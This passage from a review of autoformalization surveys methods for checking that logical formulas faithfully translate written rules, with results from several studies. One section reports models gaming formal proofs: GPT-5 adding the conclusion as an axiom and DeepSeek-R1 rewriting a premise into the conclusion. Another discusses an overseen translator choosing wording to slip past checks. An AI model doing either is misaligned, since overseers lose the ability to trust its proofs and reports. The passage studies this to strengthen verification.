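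*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that translates statements about what a piece of Java code should do into formulas. For each statement, a language model writes five candidate formulas and describes each in English. The model then checks whether the description includes every clause of the original statement and whether it adds anything. It scores each candidate eight times on a scale from −1 to 1, and Monty discards candidates that average below 0.6.

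In one of their examples, if an index is valid, the value at that index after an insertion should be the inserted element. One candidate required the index to be smaller than the length of the list, which wrongly excluded adding an element at the end. The judge detected this error and scored the candidate 0.525. Another candidate was wrong only when the inserted element was null (empty). Its English description didn't mention that case, and it got a perfect score. For such cases, Monty also runs the code to find an input on which the two leading candidates give different results, then prompts the programmer to say what should happen.

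With Qwen2.5-Coder, the first formula was right for 75.0% of 416 statements. Monty returned a formula for about 344 of them, and 91.6% of those were right. Stronger models had less room to improve. On a subset of 96 statements, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 90.6% to 92.6%. The clause comparison probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Given one right and one wrong candidate, it scores the right one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a direct judge and 50% for guessing.

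Monty did much worse on 66 deliberately false statements. It returned the right formula for 38 of them with GPT-oss and 5 with Qwen2.5-Coder. Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. That would be a serious fault in a checker, because if the translator turns a chatbot's false statement about a policy into a true formula, the check will miss the error.

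Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then compares the two formulas, which avoids comparing English with English. The paper tests this method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% of the traffic rules. When the formulas disagreed, a model decided which of the three translations was wrong, and the system repaired that one, up to three times per rule. These repairs raised agreement to 85.3%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty translation and nearly always chose the first. When Claude made that diagnosis for GPT-5.2's traffic rules, agreement rose from 82.7% to 90.7%.

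Agreement is only modest evidence of faithfulness. A small language model separately compared each original rule with its English back-translation. It rated about 16% of the pairs as unrelated or contradictory even when the two formulas agreed, and the rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high when they disagreed. One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's results. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor flaws. If the solver's result were unrelated to quality, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

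Even with better models, the method can miss errors in the first translation, because the solver never compares anything with the original sentence. Suppose the first formula leaves out "has not checked in". An accurate back-translation reads "Every passenger who cancels within 24 hours gets a refund", and an accurate retranslation gives the same faulty formula again, so the test passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Clark and Katz's version of the test, again with small models, accepted 90% of correct ProofWriter formulas but rejected only 22% of the altered ones. On LongFaithCheck, where the models rarely completed the round trip without a new mistake, it rejected almost all formulas, whether or not they were correct.

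### Trying out concrete cases

A translation into logic can be tested on concrete examples, much as pupils check an equation for a word problem by putting in numbers. Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) do this in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*. For each condition in a problem, a language model describes one situation that the condition allows and one that it forbids. The solver then checks that the formula allows the first and forbids the second.

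The main example comes from a law school admission test, in which Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formula stated this for some type of machine instead of every type. The model gave a forbidden situation in which both repair televisions. The faulty formula allowed this situation because the two could still differ on radios, so the test exposed the mistake.

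The method depends on choosing the right situations. In the refund example, Omar has not checked in and Dana has. The two obvious situations are one where Omar gets a refund, which the rule allows, and one where he doesn't, which the rule forbids. The last column adds a situation that a model might not think of.

| Formula | Omar gets a refund | Omar gets none | Dana gets none |
|---|---|---|---|
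| Faithful | possible | impossible | possible |
| Reversed implication | possible | possible | possible |
| Wrong quantifier | possible | possible | possible |
| Dropped condition | possible | impossible | impossible |

The two examples about Omar reveal the reversed implication and the wrong quantifier, because both formulas allow him to get nothing. Only Dana's case reveals the dropped condition. To catch every dropped condition, a test needs, for each condition, a case like Dana's in which only that condition fails.

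With GPT-4, 21.7% of the problems in the law school set and 75.2% of those in ProofWriter passed this test. All the answers that passed were right once Raza and Milic-Frayling had corrected some errors in the datasets. But only 50 law school problems passed, so the true error rate for that set could still be nearly 6%. Raza and Milic-Frayling also counted right answers rather than faithful formulas.

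With the weaker GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed the check. In one, the formula used a single predicate for "nice" and "kind", and no example included someone who was one but not the other. In another, the model turned "Fiona is quiet" into its negation in both the formula and the example, so the two agreed. The model also draws its examples from the conditions listed in its own program, so it writes no example for a condition it has overlooked.

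### Comparing the formula with a grammar's readings

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, takes its readings from the English Resource Grammar instead of a language model. It first checks that the proposed formula is well formed. The grammar then parses the sentence and produces each analysis in Minimal Recursion Semantics, which leaves quantifier scope open. Another program, Utool, lists every permitted way to settle the scope.

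Next, an adapter converts each result into a formula by fixed rules. If R is a quantifier's restriction and B its body, then

```
every   ∀x ( R → B )
a       ∃x ( R ∧ B )
no      ∀x ( R → ¬B )
```

If the adapter has no rule for some construction, it marks that reading as unsupported and does not guess.

The language model's formula may use different predicate names from the grammar's, so FOL-Proof pairs up the predicates before comparing formulas. It pairs them one to one, and only if they take the same number of arguments. It ignores capitalization and underscores, and treats "saw" as a form of "see". It doesn't match synonyms, so "refund" and "money back" remain different predicates. It also doesn't split one predicate into two or reorder arguments.

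Finally, the solver Z3 tests the negated equivalence for each reading. Suppose a model translates "Every student saw a teacher" as

```
∀x ∀y ( Student(x) ∧ Teacher(y) → Saw(x, y) )
```

Z3 could answer with a situation in which Ana is the only student and has seen Ms Cole but not Mr Diaz. Both of the grammar's readings are true there and the model's formula is false, so it matches neither. FOL-Proof returns one of four verdicts:

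| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to at least one reading |
| NotDerivable | The search was complete, and the formula differs from every reading that the adapter could convert |
| Abstain | The search was incomplete, the adapter lacked a rule, or the solver gave no answer |
| InvalidCandidate | The formula has a syntax error, a free variable or a predicate with inconsistent arguments |

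A single matching analysis is enough to certify a formula, but rejecting a formula requires a complete search. The language model picks a meaning, and the grammar only has to confirm that the sentence can have it. This suits the grammar well, because its weakness as a translator is picking the intended analysis from a long list.

### How well FOL-Proof performs

On the single-change tests, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one, across 25,881 cases from ProofWriter, 36,749 from PrOntoQA and 2,000 from LongFaithCheck. For ProofWriter, however, Clark and Katz started from formulas that FOL-Proof had already certified, so it was certain to accept them. When they ran it on all 8,049 correct ProofWriter formulas, it accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. It accepted all the correct formulas in the other benchmarks.

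In another test, FOL-Proof checked translations written by the three small models and agreed with the reference answers on at least 99.7% of them in every benchmark. The ProofWriter part used only the 4,602 sentences that the adapter supports, or 57% of the total.

To test how certification affects reasoning, Clark and Katz passed the translations to a program that derives conclusions from rules. The table gives the percentage of all problems that were solved, then the percentage of attempted problems that were answered correctly.

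| Formulas used | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First one that compiles | 76.5 / 85.2 | 85.3 / 88.4 | 51.1 / 98.6 |
| Certified if available, otherwise unchecked | 79.0 / 88.0 | 92.8 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100 |
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 56.7 / 100 |

When the program used only certified formulas, all its answers were right, but it solved barely a quarter of the ProofWriter problems because it can't solve a problem that contains even one uncertified sentence. If each sentence had an independent 93.4% chance of certification, only about 25% of 20-sentence problems would be fully certified. A company's rulebook is longer than that, so a checker would probably need people to settle the uncertified sentences one by one.

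FOL-Proof can also send a rejected formula back to the model for repair. Clark and Katz tested this on 500 rejected LongFaithCheck formulas, allowing three attempts at each. The model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases when it was told only that its formula had failed, 22.8% when it was given a short diagnosis of the error, and 62.6% when it was shown the closest readings as complete formulas. The last figure is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because the model can copy a formula from the list. The certificate then confirms that the sentence can have that meaning, but the model's output is no longer separate evidence that the writer intended it. The reading closest to a wrong formula may also be the wrong reading.

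### What the certificate leaves open

FOL-Proof handles only a small part of English. The default adapter covers plain statements with properties and relations between two things, along with negation, "and", "or", "every", "some" and certain conditionals. It excludes modality (words such as "may" and "must"), pronouns that refer back to other sentences, quantifiers such as "most", most relative clauses and most uses of tense. These are common in company rules. The target logic also has no functions, so it can't express Hours(x) ≤ 24 or the refund rule at the start of this reference.

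Longer sentences are also a problem because FOL-Proof checks at most 20 analyses per sentence by default, although Clark and Katz raised the limit for sentences on which it had abstained. Wikipedia sentences have hundreds of analyses on average, so the search would often be incomplete on ordinary text. FOL-Proof could then still certify a formula but not reject one.

Each new domain also needs its own adapter settings. For example, "the cat" names one individual in RuleTaker, but "cat" is a class in PrOntoQA. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write these settings, then tested them on benchmark cases and fixed them. A mistake by that model could therefore enter the grammar's side of the comparison, though it would be in a short list of rules that a person can review once. Fitting the settings to each benchmark's conventions probably also explains some of the near-perfect agreement.

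The comparison with other methods provides little evidence about the best judges available now, because its judges and translators were small models from 2024. A current frontier model would probably judge these short formulas much better. The comparison also used adapted versions of VeriTrans, Monty and the solver-based round trip.

On the models' translations, FOL-Proof certified only 52 formulas that disagreed with the reference, and these fall into three groups. Five were for sentences such as "Some A likes every B", where either quantifier can take wider scope. Another five translated sentences of the form "Some A is not P" as meaning that no A is P. The other 42 translated sentences of the form "As are not B" as meaning only that not every A is a B. The grammar permits these last two kinds of reading, but speakers would hardly ever intend them.

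In a rulebook, such readings would change the checker's verdicts. Suppose the rule is "Basic fares are not refundable" and the certified formula means that at least one basic fare is not refundable. If a chatbot promises a refund on a basic fare, the promise breaks the rule but doesn't contradict the formula, so the checker abstains when it should reject. If "Some fares are not refundable" were translated as "No fare is refundable", the checker would reject correct promises.

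### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

The errors discussed so far have been unintentional, but a model that has to produce both a formalization and a proof could also choose a translation because it makes the proof work. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, which they define as an unfaithful formalization that allows a proof a faithful one would not. This definition doesn't require them to establish what the model intended.

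One study gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, and asked for formalizations and proofs in the language of the proof assistant Lean. In one condition, the model could answer true, false or uncertain. In another, it had to prove a given answer or report failure, and it attempted each problem twice, once to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. If the premises are consistent and the formalization is faithful, at most one of these attempts can succeed, so two successes reveal a problem. A further condition added pressure with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

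The models rarely gamed the task and usually reported failure when they could not prove the requested answer. Most of the FOLIO problems on which both directions succeeded already had contradictory premises. The judge classed the formalization as faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers with valid proofs. The hint had some effect. With it, 17 of 49 of these wrong answers involved unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other conditions.

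Kim and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first wrote the formalization, then had to prove the theorem without changing anything. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. It tended to do this after failed attempts at a proof. Comparing the two files reveals such additions. A system could also prevent them by having an ordinary program insert the original axioms and take only the proof from the model.

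DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked text, but some of its formalizations were already unfaithful. In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a step linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". The answer matched the expected one, the proof was valid, and the judge found nothing wrong. GPT-5 kept the premise about Tokyo, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain".

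These results are only partly reassuring. Kim and colleagues looked for wrong answers, proofs in both directions and changed axioms, and the Tokyo case shows none of these. They also sampled some correct answers, but used the same judge to assess them. The models gained nothing from a successful proof, and a model whose training rewards approved outputs could behave differently. One precaution is to translate each sentence separately, so that the translator can't tailor a premise to make the conclusion easy to prove.

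### Why the test should not share the translator's errors

Planting errors in translations shows how often a faithfulness test misses random mistakes. In use, the test has to catch the mistakes a particular translator makes, and it will miss more of them if it misreads text in the same way as the translator, just as two models accept more false claims when their errors are correlated.

A judge from the same model family is the most vulnerable to this problem. Examples written by the translator help somewhat, because describing a situation is a different task from writing a formula. They don't help if the model has misinterpreted the sentence, for instance by reading "the next day" as "within 24 hours". A hand-written grammar makes very different errors, such as missing words and absurd analyses, and is unlikely to repeat a language model's misreadings.

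Independence matters more when the translator is the model under oversight. If that model favours formulas that pass, the average miss rate no longer describes the risk, because one wrong formula that passes is enough to defeat the check. When the judge is a language model, nobody can predict which wrong formulas might pass. FOL-Proof accepts only readings that the grammar and adapter permit, but these include the weak reading of "Basic fares are not refundable", and a model that writes both the text and the formula can choose ambiguous wording. Testing every permitted reading, as with the grammar's analyses, would remove most of this risk.

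## Writing the rules formally and confirming what they say

A faithfulness test compares a formula with a sentence, but the sentences in written policies often leave open decisions that must be made to write the formula. Somebody has to make those decisions, and somebody who knows the policy's purpose has to confirm them.

### From sentences to formulas

Suppose a company that rents out meeting rooms has this policy:

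> Customers who cancel a booking with reasonable notice get a refund. Holiday bookings are non-refundable unless the venue is closed.

Whoever formalizes the policy starts by choosing a vocabulary. "Refundable" has to be a property of bookings, not customers, because one customer can have several bookings. If it is a yes-or-no property, the rules can't express half a refund. "Holiday" presumably means a public holiday, but the policy doesn't list the dates, and the company may have venues in several countries. Language models can produce a first draft, as in Amazon's policy model creator and AWS Greenlight, but the draft involves the same choices.

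The next step is to define the terms. The formalizer could define "reasonable notice" as a number of hours, such as 48, but then has to decide which hours count. A customer who cancels a 9 a.m. Monday booking at 6 p.m. on Friday gives 63 hours' notice, but perhaps no working hours. A fixed number also removes discretion that the company may want, for instance to be more lenient with small rooms than large ones.

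Another way is to leave the term undefined and have a person decide each case. The rule then stays close to the text, but the solver depends on that person's judgment as one of its facts. A compromise is to settle only the clear cases:

```
∀x ( Notice(x) ≥ 72 → Reasonable(x) )
∀x ( Notice(x) < 24 → ¬Reasonable(x) )
```

The checker can reach a verdict with 80 hours' notice but abstains with 40. Some systems ask the user instead of abstaining. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes one that looks for vague requirements and asks about them before it translates anything.

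With x standing for a cancelled booking, the two sentences become

```
Rule 1   ∀x ( Reasonable(x) → Refund(x) )
Rule 2   ∀x ( Holiday(x) ∧ ¬Closed(x) → ¬Refund(x) )
```

### Consistent, complete and intended

A set of rules is consistent if it never produces contradictory verdicts on the same case, and complete if it produces a verdict on every case. These two rules are neither consistent nor complete.

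| Notice | Public holiday | Venue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasonable | no | open or closed | refund |
| reasonable | yes | closed | refund |
| reasonable | yes | open | conflict |
| too short | no | open or closed | none |
| too short | yes | closed | none |
| too short | yes | open | no refund |

A solver that receives only the two rules finds no contradiction, because both can be true as long as nobody cancels a holiday booking in good time while the venue is open. It has to search for a case that meets the conditions of two rules with opposite conclusions to find the conflict, and for a case that meets the conditions of no rule to find the gaps. A person could list the eight combinations of conditions here, but a policy with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million.

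The gaps come from reading "if" as "if" and not as "if and only if". The conflict comes from an exception that nobody wrote down, since the company presumably wants the holiday rule to override the notice rule. Here are two ways to repair both faults:

```
A   ∀x ( Refund(x) ↔ Reasonable(x) ∧ ( ¬Holiday(x) ∨ Closed(x) ) )
B   ∀x ( Refund(x) ↔ Closed(x) ∨ ( Reasonable(x) ∧ ¬Holiday(x) ) )
```

Both versions are consistent and complete, but they give different results when the venue is closed and the notice is short. Suppose a pipe bursts two hours before a meeting, the venue closes, and the customer cancels. The customer gets a refund under version B but not under version A, because the notice was too short. Most companies would probably want B. A solver can find this case by searching for a booking on which the two versions differ, but it can't determine which version the company intends.

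Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Even experts can misjudge one. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should return the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring every element of the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because it has "if" where it needs "if and only if".

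An automatic test exposed the fault. It changes examples of correct results and measures how many of the changed results the specification rejects. Across the evaluation, such tests found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which human reviewers had missed. But somebody has to supply the correct examples, and for a company policy that means deciding cases like the burst pipe.

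### Can people read formal rules?

If only people can confirm the intent, they need to understand what the rules allow. Many rules involve time, and researchers have mostly studied comprehension with temporal logics, which add operators for it. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles numbers and time limits. In STL, "the blind stays closed for the next five minutes" and "the blind is closed at some point in the next five minutes" differ by one letter:

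```
G[0,300] blind_closed
F[0,300] blind_closed
```

G stands for "globally" and F for "finally", and the numbers are seconds.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, most of them without training in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. For each case, they saw a starting position and a specification for the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether this was because no plan could meet the specification or because some plan that met it could lose.

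Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. This is the worst kind of bias for a safety review, because the reviewer approves rules that let something go wrong. The researchers suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

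People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested 55 participants on questions with two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Some participants had to draw example routes before answering, and for some of these a program also checked whether each route met the specification. The two groups that drew routes averaged 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for participants who drew none, and the differences were not significant.

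Participants in both experiments had a hard task because they had to consider every possible plan. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave people a less demanding one, which was to translate short formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL) into English, and English sentences into formulas. LTL has no numbers or time limits. The questions came from a first round with 90 students, and the table gives the percentage of wrong answers in later rounds.

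| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course (57 enrolled) | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24 | 47 |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". Take the invented rule "After a customer opts out, the company never emails them again". If OptOut is true only at the moment of opting out, the correct formula is

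```
G ( OptOut → G ¬Email )
```

Without the inner G, the formula forbids an email only at that moment, and the company could send one the next day.

When reading LTL, about half of the 57 students missed that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. If a bank used this "until" to formalize "The account stays locked until the customer confirms their identity", an account whose owner never confirms would break the rule, even if it stayed locked forever.

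People can read some formal rules. Most of the researchers' translations into English were right, and the refund formulas above may be easier to read because they have no temporal operators. But a company learns very little by getting its lawyers to approve a page of formulas. Readability ratings are weak evidence too. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as reference ones for both clarity and accuracy. Given how confident Siu and colleagues' participants were when they were wrong, such ratings can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

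### Showing people what the rules allow

A program can instead work out what a rule allows and show people the result. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, which does this for cloud access policies, the rules that control who may use which files. In the paper's example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics. The policy allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to all files except those in two folders. It is hard to see which files people can still read because the restriction is a denial with exceptions.

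PolicySummarizer translates the policy into a formula and builds an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the file names that the policy allows. From this it derives a regular expression, which is a pattern describing a set of strings. The musician's exact pattern has over 4,000 characters, so a language model proposes a shorter one:

```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
```

The tool then compares the two patterns by counting the strings that they match, up to a fixed length:

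similarity = strings that both match / strings that at least one matches

If the similarity is below a threshold that the user sets, the tool discards the short pattern and shows the exact one. A mistake by the language model can therefore make the summary harder to read, but not very inaccurate. The similarity averaged 0.93 across 746 policies from three cloud providers. For the Amazon policies, 497 of 546 short patterns were exact, and 27 had essentially no overlap with the correct pattern.

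High similarity is not enough for security. If a policy allows access to 1,000 files and the summary omits one, the similarity is 0.999, but the missing file could be the payroll file. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a similarity threshold of 1 for high-assurance reviews.

In their user study, 41 graduate students and software engineers answered questions about policies in their raw form, then answered the same questions with the tool. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

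| Question | Raw policy | With PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61 | 100 |
| Name one allowed path outside the reports folder | 71 | 85 |
| Which paths did the change add? | 44 | 95 |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 39 | 93 |

The change made the policy look different but did not affect which requests it allowed, and many participants inferred changes that were not there.

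The rise from 39% to 93% probably overstates the tool's effect, because every participant saw the raw policies first. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that seeing the question twice could by itself have raised accuracy to at most about 70%, more than half of the gain. The answer was also close to what the tool displays, so a program that only reported "no difference" would have helped as much on this question. The study covered only two scenarios.

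The English version that Siu and colleagues used in the STL experiments put the symbols into words, but participants still had to work out the consequences. PolicySummarizer works them out, so people only have to compare the result with what they want. For the meeting-room policy, that would mean showing the company the table of cases instead of the formulas.

Individual examples can do a similar job. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs for a request, finds inputs on which they differ, and asks the user which result is right. If the request is for the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" shows that the user doesn't want duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The burst pipe question works the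 same way, by separating version A from version B. Specialists also benefit from examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates driving scenarios from an international standard into STL. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, used a tool that generates examples to refine their formulas.

In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) return to plain English, but for one requirement at a time. A language model translates a requirement into STL, and the system restates the formula in words for the user to accept or correct. When a model wrote F for the projector blind, the system said the blind would be closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds", which is easy to recognize as wrong. Users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions (72%). With the four strongest models, acceptance rates ranged from 92.5% to 100%. Acceptance shows only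 that the user was satisfied, but in a separate audit, experts found 629 of 634 accepted formulas correct.

This is consistent with the result of Siu and colleagues, because recognizing whether one sentence matches what someone wants is much easier than working out whether several sentences together guarantee an outcome. A company could confirm both sentences of the meeting-room policy this way without noticing that they conflict.

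### Controlled languages

A controlled natural language is a restricted form of a language such as English in which every sentence has exactly one meaning. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which researchers at the University of Zurich began developing in the 1990s, is a well-known example. A program translates ACE texts into discourse representation structures, the nested boxes described earlier, and these can be converted to first-order logic.

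ACE avoids ambiguity through fixed conventions. In "A visitor sees a man with a telescope", "with a telescope" always modifies the verb, so the visitor has the telescope. A writer who wants the man to have it must write "a man who has a telescope". Quantifiers take scope in the order in which they appear, so "Every student sees a teacher" allows a different teacher for each student.

ACE has no past or future tense and excludes many ordinary constructions, so most existing policies would need rewriting. Writers also have to learn which sentences the program accepts. Readers can read the text without training, but they may misread it if they don't know the conventions. For example, they may think the telescope is the man's. The program can reduce this risk by returning a paraphrase that shows how it interpreted each sentence.

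A controlled language also determines only the structure of a sentence. "Reasonable notice" is grammatical in ACE, but it becomes a predicate that nobody has defined. The ACE translation would also not show that the holiday rule is supposed to override the notice rule.

Forms are even more restrictive. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface that lets people without training in logic ask about an agent's behaviour by filling in the blanks of a fixed pattern. This makes syntax errors nearly impossible, but users can express only what the designers anticipated.

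### Astrogator

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, use a readable formal language to check programs. Their system, Astrogator, is for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers from a central machine, the controller. The request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" is ambiguous because both paths could be on the remote computer, or one could be on the controller. The researchers meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six language models they tried wrote code that copied the file from the controller.

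In Astrogator's query language, the user has to state the location. For moving a file, a query looks like this:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
     to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

In the intended system, a language model would write the query and the user would confirm it before the system checks any code. The query language leaves out technical details that a user might approve without understanding. For example, the package that installs the numpy library has different names on different operating systems, so the query contains only "numpy" and Astrogator looks up the right name. A verifier then works out what a generated program would do and compares this with the query.

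Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 21 tasks. Six models wrote ten programs for each, 1,260 in all, of which 334 were correct.

| Programs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 277 | 57 |
| Incorrect | 70 | 856 |

The verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones. However, 70 of the 347 programs it accepted, about one in five, were wrong. The share is high partly because the models wrote so many incorrect programs. Most of the models were small, and current models would probably do better.

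Of the 70 false passes, 49 came from one task, copying a file within the remote computer. The programs instead copied it from the controller, the same mistake that motivated the query language. The verifier passed them because they would work if the controller happened to have a file with the right contents. It reports such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but the evaluation accepted programs without user review. Of the 70 false passes, 61 depended on assumptions of this kind. If users rejected all 61 programs and none of the correct ones, only 9 of 286 accepted programs would be wrong, or about 3%.

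Another seven false passes came from a gap in the rules. One task was to create a file if it didn't already exist, and some programs overwrote the file even if it did. The query had an "if" but no "otherwise", and the verifier permits actions that the query doesn't mention. People would assume that an existing file should stay unchanged. Councilman and colleagues suggest treating such a query as if it ended with "otherwise do not modify" the file.

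The researchers wrote all the queries themselves, so these results don't show whether ordinary users would notice a wrong one. The queries are much closer to English than STL is, but participants in the STL experiments were no more accurate with English, even though they preferred it.

### Does cheaper proof make specifications the bottleneck?

Writing proofs used to be the laborious part of formal verification, but language models now write many of them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has therefore moved to choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but their reasoning is hard to dispute. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) likewise calls for careful review and testing of specifications, because a proof checker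 can't detect a mistake in one.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false claim follows from it. The proof is valid, but it establishes nothing about the original problem. They also cite a test in which specifications that language models wrote for real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

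Models may also reduce the work of writing specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write specifications of existing software and check them without human help. This is useful for specifying how a program behaves, but less useful for deciding what a refund policy should be, because no program contains the answer.

A stronger reply is that writing a specification is useful even if nobody proves anything from it, because the work exposes errors. Tolmach and Klaus accept this, and describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a piece of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a single project,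 a simulation, in which having an AI system review the specification before it wrote any code took about a sixth as long as the alternative approach, and the first program it generated was correct.

The meeting-room policy supports both sides. Writing it as formulas exposed a conflict and several gaps that are easy to overlook in the text, and the company could correct the text even if it never used a solver. But version A has no conflicts or gaps, and a checker that used it would always refuse the refund after the burst pipe. Someone at the company has to consider that case and decide that the customer should get the refund.

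## Checking answers and reasoning against written rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. It went on general sale in August 2025. In its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the policy. An and colleagues, who built the system, explain how it works and how often it is right.

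### From a document to a policy model

The service begins by turning the policy into a policy model, which consists of variables, their types and a set of rules. A program cuts the document into short pieces, and a language model looks in each piece for statements that logic can express. The model writes these in SMT-LIB, the solver language from the refund example, and gets the error messages back if its code is malformed. For a park that charges 75% of the normal fee in the low season, the rule is

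```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
```

where "=>" means "if … then". Each variable also gets an English description, in this case "Whether the admission day is in the low season".

Two pieces of a document may use different names for the same thing, so another program merges variables that are close in meaning. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The rules contain no quantifiers, so each describes a single case, such as one visitor's admission. An and colleagues argue that policies written for people rarely need quantifiers.

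Reviewers can then check the formal model. Automatic checks flag contradictory rules and unused variables. Reviewers can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in stiff English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can distort the wording. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate situations for them to judge, similar to the burst pipe example.

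An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy states early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The first draft of the policy model missed the connection and contained both of these rules:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)
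```

If the airline refuses to let someone board and the flight then leaves, the rules both grant and deny that passenger a refund. The checker could not confirm a correct answer about such a passenger, but it displayed the two rules, so a reviewer could see what to fix. Other problems required a decision about the policy itself. For example, the policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether people who travelled anyway can claim one.

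Vetting took several hours of work. Of the 62 test answers, 44 were correct and 18 were wrong. Vetting raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 and cut the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0. With so few wrong answers, a checker that approves 15% of them on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who did the vetting.

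### Three translations of each answer

When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C, using the policy model's variables. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise about the visitor's money and the conclusion isEntryAllowed. A solver then compares the translations with one another, whereas FOL-Proof compares a formula with a grammar's readings of the sentence. Each pair of premises and conclusion gets a score:

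confidence = translations that entail P → C and leave P possible / all translations

The condition on P excludes translations that entail P → C only because they make P impossible.

Suppose a chatbot writes "You cancelled the next day, so you get a refund". Two models take "the next day" to mean at most 24 hours, and the third takes it to mean at most 48:

```
Models 1 and 2    hours ≤ 24 → refundable
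Model 3           hours ≤ 48 → refundable
```

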